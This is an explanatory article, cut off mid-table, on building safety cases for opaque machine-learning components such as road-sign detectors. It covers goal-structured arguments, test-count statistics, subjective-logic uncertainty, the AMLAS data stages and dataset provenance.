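# Opaque machine-learning models in safety cases: what evidence about data, design choices and explanations can supply

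## What is a safety case, and what cannot be inspected in a trained model?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The developer normally writes it. The assurers who judge it may be the developer's own safety engineers, an independent assessor or a regulator. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards or regulations require one. Much of the practice developed for machinery and for software that a reviewer can read. Many newer systems contain a trained model, which is a function that a learning algorithm produces from data and stores as numerical parameters. Such a model may find road signs in a camera image or tumours in a scan. Nobody can check a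 large model by reading it, which changes what a safety case has to contain.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw safety cases in a graphical notation that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the work of a group within the Safety-Critical Systems Club, an English body for safety engineers. An argument, in this usage, is a connected series of claims that together aim to establish one overall claim. Each claim rests on narrower claims or, at the bottom, on evidence such as a test report. The context fixes the conditions under which a claim holds. An invented case for a car that reads road signs might start like this:

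- Claim: in daylight, at speeds up to 50 km/h, the car detects a stop sign in time to stop before the junction.
- Argument: the car needs 30 metres to stop from that speed, so detecting the sign from 40 metres away leaves a margin.
- Evidence: braking records, and detection distances for 2,000 stop signs that played no part in development.

The context here is the phrase about daylight and speed, so the argument does not apply at night. An assurer can challenge any part of it. For example, the 2,000 signs may include none with snow on them, or the braking records may come only from dry roads. A neatly drawn argument can still be false. SCSC states explicitly that the notation only documents what somebody asserts, and it advises reviewers to argue against the case as well as for it.

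Context matters so much because safety is a property of a system in use and is different from a detector's accuracy. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a motorway sign that applies only to vehicles leaving at the next junction. A detector may identify the sign correctly but place it wrongly, causing the car to stop on the main carriageway. Mistaking a 30 mph sign for a 60 mph sign creates a different hazard, though each error might count as one mistake in an accuracy score.

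### How a model learns from examples

Developers usually build a sign detector by supervised learning. They collect video frames, and people label each one with the right answer, such as a box around every sign and the sign's name. A computer represents one high-definition frame as a list of more than six million numbers. The labelled examples are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is a frame and y is its label. The developers assume that some unknown function f gives the right label for any frame, and they look for a function h that comes close to f.

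They look among functions of one fixed form. A neural network, the most common form for images, consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights are the network's main parameters. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe training as a search for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the examples. Loss is a number that measures how far an output lies from its label. For a numerical output it is often the squared difference, so the quantity to minimise is

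(1/n) × [(y₁ − h(x₁))² + … + (yₙ − h(xₙ))²].

The usual training method is gradient descent. The algorithm starts from initial weights, works out which small change to each would reduce the average loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats. The final weights are the trained model. People choose the form of the network and the rule for adjusting its weights, but not the individual weights.

A low loss on the training data is weak evidence that a model will work on new data, because the model can overfit, meaning that it fits accidental features of its examples. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the example of a model that should find anomalies in X-ray images but might learn to recognise the printed name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive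 cases. Developers therefore hold some examples back from training. They use validation data during development to check progress and compare settings, and test data afterwards to measure the finished model on new examples. Assurers may want a further set, called verification data, that the developers never see.

Other kinds of learning use no labels, or replace them with a reward for reaching a goal. Some systems keep learning after they enter service. Adelard largely excludes these systems because a safety case for one would have to show that every possible later change is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. The discussion below likewise covers models whose parameters stay fixed after training.

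### From requirement to behaviour

Assurance of conventional software, as Adelard describes it, depends on engineers putting their intent into a design, and on other people being able to trace that intent through to the code and remove any faults they find. For example, a tank might have a relief valve that must open when the pressure passes 8 bar. A designer specifies a routine that reads the pressure sensor, and a programmer writes a line that compares the reading with 8 and opens the valve. A reviewer can trace that line back to the requirement. If the programmer typed 80, a competent reviewer will see the mistake, and correcting it changes only one line.

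For a detector that must find people in an image, the chain starts in the same way but then breaks, because nobody can write down the right output for every possible image. Adelard remarks that if somebody could, the function could probably be built without machine learning. The written requirement therefore stays general, and the training data supplies the detail that a specification normally would. The two can disagree without anyone noticing. If the developers mean "people" to include wheelchair users but the training examples contain none, the data specifies something narrower than the requirement.

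The problem was already familiar in the car industry. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which is based on the assumption that engineers specify each component fully and check each refinement against its specification. A training set breaks that assumption because it is always incomplete. They also doubted that anyone could fully specify a category like "pedestrian". A rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall will filter out some false detections, but it does not define a pedestrian. Successful training does not count as verification either, because a model that fits its training set is correct only relative to that set, whose adequacy is in question.

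Suppose the detector goes into service and misses stop signs behind leaves. Its output came from a great many weights acting together, so there is no mistyped line of code to find, and Adelard considers it often very difficult, or even meaningless, to attribute a failure to particular weights. The developers can add leafy signs to the data and retrain the model. But retraining alters its behaviour on all inputs, including those it handled well, and for all but the simplest models nobody can predict how. Even the order of the training examples can make a significant difference. Any change to the data or the training process is therefore likely to require validating the whole model again, whereas a repair to conventional software might require checks on only the affected parts.

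Salay and colleagues estimated that about 40% of the 34 techniques ISO 26262 prescribed for individual software units could not be applied to a trained model. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes doesn't apply to a model without variable names. Walk-throughs, in which reviewers step through the code together, would need adapting for a neural network. Tests at boundary values carried over unchanged because they don't require reading the code. The estimate refers to the 2011 edition, and a separate specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, came out in 2024, so I would not rely on the percentage today.

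Parts of a machine-learning system can still be inspected or traced. The program that runs the model is ordinary code, and engineers can prove that it is free of certain run-time errors. A short decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, can be read from top to bottom. Even for a neural network, as Salay and colleagues point out, engineers can trace the general requirement up to the hazards it addresses, write down what the data must contain, and check the data against that. They still lack a link from the data to the system's behaviour. Adelard thinks it will be challenging, if not impossible, to demonstrate that good data and a suitable algorithm are sufficient for the behaviour the system needs.

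### What is closed to inspection, and why

A trained model is opaque when people cannot tell by examining it what it has learned or why it gave a particular output. A safety case must also address whether anyone can tell that an output is right when it arrives. These are three separate problems, though people easily confuse the third with the first two.

Anyone who holds a trained model's parameters can calculate its output for any input, but may still not know which patterns in the world the learned function as a whole picks up. This is true even of developers, who have the best access. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, write of large language models on their interpretability research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every company at the frontier of AI development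 now has a team assigned to work out what its own AI is doing.

Explaining a single output is a narrower task than understanding the whole model. An investigator may want to know only why the detector mistook a particular 30 sign for a 60, and could perhaps learn that a sticker on the sign was responsible without understanding the rest of the model. Adelard holds that current AI technologies cannot meaningfully explain why they produced a certain output, though it accepts that decision trees and some other simple models are easier to explain. This is a strong claim, given how many explanation methods researchers have proposed.

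Inspecting a model may not show whether its output is correct, because that depends on the world. A passenger can often check a model's reading of a road sign by looking at the sign, but an operator warned that a pump will fail in three weeks has nothing to compare the warning with today. Adelard expects the difficulty to be greatest where a model performs a function that neither people nor conventional software could perform, because operators and monitoring systems may then have no independent way to recognise a failure. Some models attach a confidence score to an output, but this is a poor substitute for an independent check because there is little evidence that the score matches the probability of being right. There may also be too little time for a check, since a safety driver in an autonomous car has to notice an error early enough to prevent a collision.

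These difficulties can occur separately. The pump warning might come from a decision tree that fits on one page. The function and its reasons are then plain, but no one knows whether the warning is true until the pump fails or doesn't. By contrast, an unreadable network might propose a maintenance plan that an engineer checks in full before anyone acts on it. A safety case for the planner can rely largely on that check. For the pump warning, or for a sign detector at speed, the assurer needs grounds for confidence before the system enters service.

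Disclosing a model would not remove every cause of its opacity. In her 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes. The first is secrecy, when a company or state keeps its system to itself. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code or the mathematics of learning even when they have access to it. The third is the scale of the model and the way it works, with very many inputs and parameters combining in ways that do not match the steps of human reasoning.

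Disclosure removes opacity caused by secrecy, and a confidential submission is enough to remove it for a regulator. Disclosure alone does not help a reader without technical training, although it allows that reader to bring in a specialist. Neither disclosure nor a specialist removes opacity caused by scale. A regulator who receives every parameter of a large network can usefully run the model and test it independently, but is no closer to understanding it by reading the parameters.

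Stein and Raidl argue that the training process is also opaque, even to the designers, who have full access to it. They compare training with complex systems in nature because small differences in the starting weights can grow, as a ball on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side after the slightest push. Each adjustment also affects the next, and the whole path depends on the training data. Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so they conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their argument is conceptual, but it fits what engineers had observed. Salay and colleagues noted that training twice on the same data can give different results, and that the resulting models may behave alike while differing widely in structure. Full records of a training run show what the developers did and can help someone reproduce it, but they don't explain why training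 produced this model rather than another.

An assurer who cannot read the model has four sources of evidence. The first, testing the model's outputs, is the most direct, but tests can cover only a small fraction of the inputs a camera might deliver. The second is the data, which can be open to examination even when the model is not. Adelard expects the justification of the data to form a core part of the safety case. The third is the design choices, which are what people decided to predict, from which inputs, with which algorithm and settings, and why. The fourth is explanation methods, which are meant to extract from the trained model some account of what influenced it.

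## How much can tests of a model's outputs show?

An assurer can test a model without understanding it, by supplying inputs and judging whether the outputs are right. If the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use, the failure rate in the test is a good guide to the failure rate in use, and standard statistics give the margin of error. Most of the difficulty lies in establishing that resemblance, because a list of passes and failures does not record where the inputs came from.

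### How many clean tests a claim needs

A fixed model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so it can seem odd to speak of its probability of failure. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, locates the chance in the world. The model is either right or wrong on each possible input, but nobody knows which input will come next. If h is the trained model and f is the unknown function that gives the right answer, the failure probability is

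p = Σ Pr(x), summed over every input x for which h(x) ≠ f(x).

The value of p therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the model. A detector that fails mostly in snow has a higher p in Norway than in Spain.

Safety standards have traditionally set no target probability for software faults, because these faults are systematic and engineers are supposed to find and remove them. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, argue that learned components need a target anyway, since some faults will probably survive every attempt at removal. Pai shows how engineers might derive such a target for a camera system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about No Entry signs. The pilot is looking out too, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of one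 in 1,000 per flight hour. Once engineers divide this allowance among the ways the system can fail, the learned component may miss a sign on at most 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000 per sign.

Suppose now that every test is an independent draw from the inputs in use. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A short clean run proves little, because a model that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. To claim with confidence 1 − d that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a model failing at rate p would get through it with probability d at most:

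(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ d.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/d) / −ln(1 − p). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) almost equals p, which leaves

n ≈ ln(1/d) / p.

For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(1/d) is nearly 3. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 then takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Pai's target of 2 in 10,000 takes about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a failure. The 95% means that a model that only just missed the target would pass such a run one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular model meets the target, which also depends on how confident the assurer was before testing.

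The claim can still be supported after one failure, but the number of tests needed rises from 30,000 to about 47,000. Kläs and colleagues give an example in which a component must miss fewer than 0.2% of stop signs and the assurer wants 99.99% confidence. A miss rate of exactly 0.2% would mean 200 misses in 100,000 test images, but the component must miss fewer than 149 to support the claim at that confidence.

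The same formula works for distance. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) use a target of one collision per 3.85 million km. Multiplying by 3 gives about 11.5 million km without a collision (they print 11.6). One car driving day and night at 60 km/h would take 22 years, though a fleet could do it much sooner. Testing becomes impractical for rarer harms. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. They assume, for illustration, that human drivers cause 10 deaths in a billion hours. Showing by road tests alone that a car does better would take about 300 million hours without a death, or 1,000 cars driving nonstop for 34 years. They call this the "approval trap". Updating the model partway through would make the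 problem worse, because the earlier hours would have been driven with a different model.

### What the count takes for granted

The formula contains only n, p and d, so everything about the quality of the tests has to be assumed. The outputs cannot confirm any of these assumptions.

The tests must be a random sample from the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and each condition must appear about as often as it will in use. A developer who photographs 30,000 stop signs on summer afternoons can get a flawless result that doesn't show how the system will perform on winter mornings. The record of that test would look the same as the record of a good one, so an assurer can tell them apart only by learning how, when and where the developer took the photographs.

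The draws must also be independent of each other, which affects what counts as one test. Pai's sign detector examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if it finds one in enough of them. Those images show the same sign in the same light, so if the detector misses the sign in one image, it is more likely to miss it in the next. If a developer collects 12 such images of each of 2,500 signs, the resulting 30,000 images are closer to 2,500 independent tests than to 30,000.

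A pass means only that the model's output matched the label. If the labeller and the model both overlooked the same pedestrian in dark clothing, the test records no error. The test images must also be new to the model, which rules out near copies of training images.

Held-out test data usually come from the same collection as the training data, so, as Adelard points out, any systematic fault in the collection will be present in both. If the collection has no wheelchair users, for instance, the test set will have none either, and the omission will not affect the score. Adelard accepts such a test as evidence that the model fits the data, but a separate analysis is needed to show that the data fit the world.

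Finally, both the model and its surroundings must stay as they were when tested. Retraining breaks this condition. Adelard adds that an update to another component or to the operating environment may also make the old test data irrelevant. A new camera could do this even if the model's weights stay the same.

Kläs and colleagues attach a number to this last problem. Their stop-sign component is meant for public roads in Germany, but a car may cross into France, or Germany may change the design of its signs. Nobody can test representatively for everything outside the intended domain, so they assume the worst, which is that the component fails every time it is used there. If q is the probability of being outside the domain and p is the failure probability within it, then

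overall failure probability ≤ p(1 − q) + q.

They estimate q as 0.0005 from expert judgement and records of where vehicles have been and how often signs change. The overall target of 0.002 then leaves about 0.0015 for failures inside the domain. With the same 100,000 images, the permitted number of misses falls from just under 149 to around 105. If q were above 0.002, the component could not meet its target under this assumption, even with a perfect test score. Because q grows as roads and signs change, a claim that was sound at release may later stop being so, even if the component stays the same.

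### Why testers cannot fill in the gaps

Engineers test conventional software at a few well-chosen points and infer how it behaves at others. For example, suppose a program must open a relief valve at 8 bar. If a tester knows that the program makes a single comparison and it gives the right results at 7.9 and 8.1 bar, the tester has good reason to expect the right results at 3 and 12 bar.

Testers can run such boundary tests on a trained model too, as Salay and colleagues noted, but Adelard doubts that the results would prove as much. The requirement may be too general to contain a boundary. Even where a boundary is known, drawing conclusions about inputs between the tested points requires an understanding of how the program treats them, which testers lack for a trained model. Adelard says the output of such models is often a "poorly behaved function of the inputs", with defects that can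 lie far from any expected edge. A boundary test can still reveal a fault, even if passing it supports no conclusion about neighbouring inputs.

For a sign detector, this means that correct answers at 20 metres and at 40 metres do not guarantee a correct answer at 30 metres. A correct answer on one photograph also does not guarantee a correct answer on another that a person can barely tell apart from it.

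The statistical bound avoids this difficulty because it requires no inference from one input to the next. Random draws estimate the average failure rate of a very irregular function just as well as that of a smooth one. But the bound covers only the average. Suppose a certain pattern of shadow always makes the detector fail, and occurs in one image out of 50,000. A random sample of 30,000 images has a 55% chance of not including the pattern. The detector could pass the whole run, and the claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 would be true. But people on a road where that shadow falls every evening would still face a detector that fails every time it appears. An assurer who cares about a particular hazard therefore has to think of it first and test for it deliberately.

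Adelard also points out that, to judge the results, a person usually has to label each test image or review each output, because only people could do the task before. This limits how far a developer can compensate for an irregular function by running more tests.

### Putting a number on doubtful data

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, distinguish the statistical uncertainty of a measurement from doubts about whether the evidence is valid. More tests narrow a confidence interval but don't reduce doubts about validity. Safety cases often report a precise test score in one place and discuss data quality in another. Several researchers have tried to combine both kinds of uncertainty in a single calculation.

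Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) give an example that builds on *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024). A model must achieve a recall of 98%, where recall is the share of the objects actually present that the model finds. It passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, which gives a recall of 99.5%. In a sample of 1,000 labels, 3 are wrong. The assurer has only the supplier's claim that the dataset represents real use.

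The calculation uses subjective logic, a system for reasoning with incomplete evidence. It divides the weight behind a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. Uncertainty is the weight that the evidence leaves unsettled. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, set out the rules. For r successes and s failures,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

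The 2 is a convention that makes u equal to 1 before any tests and lets it shrink as results come in. The estimate of the success rate is b + u/2, because u is split equally between success and failure. For the 40,000 tests, b is 0.99495, d is 0.00500 and u is 0.00005, so the estimate is still 99.5%.

The next step discounts this result for doubts about the labels. The same formulas, applied to 997 correct labels and 3 wrong ones, give a belief of about 0.995 that a label can be trusted. The method multiplies b and d from the test by 0.995 and adds the amount removed to u, on the reasoning that a test with an untrustworthy label should count neither for the model nor against it. A second discount, for representativeness, works the same way. With a belief of 0.99 in the supplier's word, the calculation gives the published result of 98.76%.

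| Evidence taken into account | b | d | u | Estimated recall | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Also the label check | 0.98999 | 0.00497 | 0.00504 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Also the supplier's word | 0.98009 | 0.00493 | 0.01499 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The estimate stays above the 98% target throughout, but the lower end of the interval finishes well below it. An assurer who wants confidence that the model meets the target, rather than a best guess, should reject the claim as it stands. The label check alone would have left the lower end just above 98%, but it falls below the target because the statement about representativeness is unsupported.

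The uncertainty in the last row is the same as would remain after about 130 tests on data that nobody doubted. Running another 40,000 tests on data from the same supplier would hardly reduce it, because almost none of it comes from the number of tests. A larger label check would reduce it somewhat, and evidence about how the supplier collected the data would reduce it most.

The label discount in the 98.76% estimate is easy to check by other means. Three errors in 1,000 suggest about 120 wrong labels among the 40,000. If every one of them hid a failure, there would be 320 failures and a recall of 99.2%, close to the 99.25% in the table. There is no such check for the 0.99 assigned to the supplier's word, which is a judgement. An assurer who chose 0.95 would get an estimate of 96.8% from the same tests. Herd and Burton acknowledge that their results express "subjective trust", and that further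 work must establish how well this matches the real statistical uncertainty. I would therefore use the method to find the weakest piece of evidence, but I would be wary of quoting its output as a measured failure rate.

Other examples also depend on judgement. Herd and Burton trained a network on a public collection of German traffic signs and examined its recall for construction-site signs. It found 470 of 480, or 98%. Because the sample was small, the lower end of the interval for recall was 95.6%, and a discount for errors in the model's confidence scores reduced it to 94%. They then varied the share of relevant conditions that they assumed the dataset covered, and at 90% coverage the lower end fell to 70%. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts with a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%.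 The formulas give an uncertainty of only 0.0008, but the researchers increase it by hand because they know too little about the quality of the dataset.

### Ways to need fewer tests

Since failure-free runs become impractical for rare failures, developers look for ways to reach a strong claim from fewer tests. Redundancy can reduce the number a great deal. Werling and colleagues describe a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three sensors detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Adding a small allowance for the limited sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the individual failure probabilities as p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The vote fails when two or more sensors fail together, so its failure probability is

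p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011.

A team that treated the car as a sealed box would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, which is 100 times as many encounters. (Both figures concern a best estimate. To show 0.000011 as a limit with 95% confidence, the earlier formula would require about 270,000 clean stops.)

The reduction in tests depends on multiplying the probabilities, which is valid only if the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues assume this for a first analysis because the three sensors work on different physical principles, and they also examine dependent failures in their full method. If heavy spray blinds two of the sensors at once in one encounter out of 10,000, the vote fails at least nine times as often as calculated, yet there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters include no such case. The test encounters must also still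 represent real traffic. Redundancy therefore reduces the number of tests needed, but the result depends more on these assumptions.

A monitor that flags doubtful outputs can have a similar effect. In the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues, a missed sign counts as a safety violation only if the component also fails to warn that its output may be wrong. If a monitor caught nine out of ten misses, the detector could miss ten times as many signs and still meet the same target. However, confirming that catch rate would require a representative collection of misses, which takes a long time to gather when a good detector rarely misses a sign.

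Field data are a cheaper source of tests. A manufacturer can run a new model in shadow mode, where it processes real camera images but does not control the car. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a way to use such data without assuming one failure rate for all conditions. A single rate can mislead. In an invented example, a detector misses 9 of 9,000 pedestrians on dry days and 41 of 1,000 on wet nights. The pooled miss rate is 0.5%, but it is 0.1% on dry days and 4.1% on wet nights. For a delivery van that met half its pedestrians on wet nights, the overall rate would be 2.1%, about four times the pooled figure.

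CUBICS divides the operating domain into situations, such as particular combinations of rain, wind and time of day, and keeps a separate subjective-logic estimate for each. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits the new result among the likely ones. It then combines the estimates into an overall figure, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. Herd and colleagues tried this on an object detector trained on a large collection of driving images. For detecting people, the separate estimates showed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single pooled rate hid.

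This makes better use of the tests, but it doesn't always reduce their number. Three conditions with two values each produce eight situations, and showing fewer than one failure in 10,000 in every situation would take 30,000 tests without a failure in each of the eight. A fourth condition would double the total. Herd and colleagues also assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, so a hazard that the chosen conditions don't describe, such as low sun, is still hidden in an average. The accuracy of the overall figure depends on the estimate of how often each situation occurs. A person or another system must also judge whether each output in the field was right, because a car in shadow mode collects images without labels.

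## What must be shown about the datasets?

Test results cannot show whether the test images resemble the inputs the model receives in use, so an assurer needs to know where the images came from, who labelled them and what has changed since. The training data need the same scrutiny because they take the place of a detailed specification.

Researchers at the University of York have developed a method for organising this evidence, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

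1. Scoping: safety engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet, and in what surroundings.
2. Safety requirements: they turn these into measurable requirements on the model's performance and its robustness, which is its ability to keep performing as conditions vary.
3. Data management: the team specifies, gathers and checks the data.
4. Model learning: developers train candidate models, test them, choose one and record their reasons.
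5. Verification: the team tests the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment: engineers check that the model still meets its requirements inside the complete system and on the hardware that will run it.

Each stage produces documents and part of the safety argument. If a problem arises in one stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one, for example to collect more images of fog. According to Paterson and colleagues, teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment recommendations, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts.

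### The data stage, step by step

The team starts by writing data requirements, which describe the data it needs. It also writes a report explaining why it expects such data to allow developers to build a model that meets the safety requirements. Writing the data requirements first matters because a team that has already bought a dataset can simply describe what it bought.

The requirements cover four properties, which AMLAS takes from a survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*:

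- Relevance: the data match the operating domain and the equipment the system will use.
- Completeness: the data cover the conditions that matter, in suitable combinations.
- Accuracy: the measurements and labels are correct.
- Balance: each class, and each important feature, has enough examples compared with the others.

Balance and completeness are easy to confuse. An analyst can judge balance by counting within the dataset, but has to compare the dataset with the world to judge completeness. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Male patients supplied 93.6% of the training data, although the model was meant for both sexes. Ashmore and colleagues regarded the effect of such an imbalance on a model, and how to correct it, as open problems.

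A balanced dataset may deliberately differ from real life. Adelard gives the example of a system that monitors a plant for leaks. Real operating data would contain very few leaks, so a model trained on it might recognise them poorly. The developers may therefore have good reason to include far more leaks than the plant will ever have.

Next the team produces the datasets, which can involve collecting data, preprocessing it (by resizing images or adding labels, for instance) and augmenting it with altered or simulated examples. The team records its decisions and the reasons for them in a generation log. If the road footage came from an experimental car instead of the production model, the log should explain why the difference does not matter. If many patients have no blood pressure reading and the team estimates the missing values from age, the log should describe the method and the reasons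 for choosing it.

The result is three separate datasets. Developers use the development data to train and tune the model, and the internal test data to compare candidates. They never see the verification data. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers can nearly always find a model that gets a known example right without fixing the wider weakness it exposed. If developers learn that the model fails on one photograph of a sign in fog, they may produce a model that handles that photograph but still fails in fog.

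The people who gather the verification data try to make the model fail. They look for realistic but difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk, and Paterson and colleagues accept that such a set need not be balanced or complete. But the formula for the number of clean tests requires a random sample from normal use. The failure rate on hard cases will usually be higher than the rate in normal use, by an unknown amount, and AMLAS leaves this problem to the assurer. A safety case that states a failure rate therefore needs either a random sample as well or a record of the conditions in each image so that analysts can weight the results by how often those conditions occur.

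The team then validates all three datasets against the requirements and justifies any shortfall. For example, nobody can film young children running in front of fast cars, so the team has to record the missing data and explain how it dealt with the gap.

The last step is the argument, whose main claim is that the data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model. This claim is supported by two narrower ones, that the data requirements are adequate and that the data meet them. The second is divided into one claim for each of the four properties, with the validation results as evidence. The argument shows only that the data make a safe model possible, and Hawkins and colleagues state that good data cannot guarantee one.

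### From a stop sign to a data requirement

Paterson and colleagues work through an example for a car on British roads. They first consider how many stop signs a careful human driver would miss, how many signs the car will pass, how many camera frames will show each one and how far the car needs to stop. This leads to three requirements on the detector:

- SR1: it must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign.
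- SR2: the probability of reporting a stop sign that is not there must be below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: it must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Developers need a quantity that they can calculate from labelled images, so the example replaces all three with one requirement, MLR1, that the mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90. A detector gives each possible sign a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but tends to lower precision, the share of its reports that are right. A report counts as right only if the detector's box overlaps the labelled box closely enough. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision averages this area over classes when there are several.

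The figure of 0.90 is an illustration, and meeting it does not guarantee SR1. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the signs with no false reports, and cannot find the other 10% at any threshold. Its average precision is 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, which satisfies MLR1, but SR1 allows it to miss only 5% of the signs. An assurer should therefore ask to see the team's demonstration, required by Paterson and colleagues, that its chosen threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

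A further requirement, MLR2, extends the 0.90 to a table of conditions that covers rain, fog, glare, light, damage to the sign and how much of it is hidden. Five data requirements follow:

| Requirement | Property | How the example meets it |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images represent those from the car's own camera | Relevance | A different camera took them, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
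| DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | Relevance | The images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that the UK does not use |
| DR3: each labelled box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Accuracy | The team trains its labellers and checks a random sample of boxes |
| DR4: every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of examples | Balance | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
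| DR5: the data include every viable combination of the listed conditions | Completeness | Heavy rain is too rare, so the team adds synthetic images of it |

Some of these answers are weaker than they look. Ashmore and colleagues used a dataset of German road signs as their standard example of data not relevant to the UK. Removing the German-only signs satisfies the wording of DR2, but the remaining images still show German roads, where traffic keeps to the right and most signs stand on that side. DR4 also requires British signs that Germany lacks, and removing images cannot supply them. Hawkins and colleagues advise checking that the images contain the street furniture of the country where the car will drive, and the German images would probably fail that check. An assurer could reasonably accept the German images for training if the verification images came from British roads.

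A graphics program that adds synthetic rain might draw streaks across the picture but leave out the spray from a lorry or the drops on the lens, so a model that copes well with synthetic rain could still cope badly with real rain. Ashmore and colleagues listed as unsolved the problem of showing that synthetic data suit the real operating domain. Adelard considers simulated data useful for filling gaps in other data, but doubts that much confidence could be built in a model trained on nothing else. It is sensible to keep any real heavy-rain images for verification, where they can show whether the synthetic ones worked.

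### What "complete" can mean

The table of conditions has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, damage and hidden area. The number of combinations is

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728.

DR5 covers only the "viable" combinations, so the team can leave out those that never occur, such as strong sun glare in the thickest fog, if it justifies each omission. "Complete" could still mean very different amounts of data. If every pair of conditions must appear somewhere, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign, about 20 well-chosen images could cover all 183 pairs. If every full combination must appear once, the team needs 1,728 images. One image per combination still gives almost no evidence of how often the model fails there. Showing with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 5% of signs in a given combination takes 59 independent tests without a miss, or about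 102,000 tests for the whole table.

Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven types of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, giving 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find, for example, that the dataset has no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They concede that a complete dataset is impossible for most practical systems, and ask the team to identify the gaps and explain why these do not undermine the safety case.

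The list of conditions can itself be incomplete. The stop-sign table omits faults in the car and also snow, which would raise the total to 5,184 if added at three levels. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish the inputs a model should receive in normal use from those it would receive if another part failed or someone attacked it. A fly on the camera lens is part of normal use, while a cracked lens is a failure. Adelard expects the data to cover sensor failures and accident conditions too, although real examples are scarce.

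"Complete" is therefore best taken to mean covering everything on a written list, at a stated level of detail. An assurer can then challenge the list. Knowing the gaps also helps engineers, who can design the car to slow down or hand over control when it meets conditions absent from its training data.

### What a provenance record holds

Most of these checks depend on knowing the history of the data. Adelard treats provenance, the record of where a dataset came from and what has been done to it since, as a key factor in whether a team can obtain representative data. Data from the intended application are the most convincing but often scarce. Commercial and open-source collections are larger, but they may mix sources in different proportions from the intended application, and a team can analyse the difference only if the supplier discloses the sources.

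A useful record has at least seven kinds of entry. The details below are invented, for a set of German road images like the one in the example:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | 40,000 frames from a mapping company that filmed in Bavaria |
| Collection | Camera model and mounting height; daytime, March to September |
| Consent and permission | The licence allows training; the company blurred faces and number plates |
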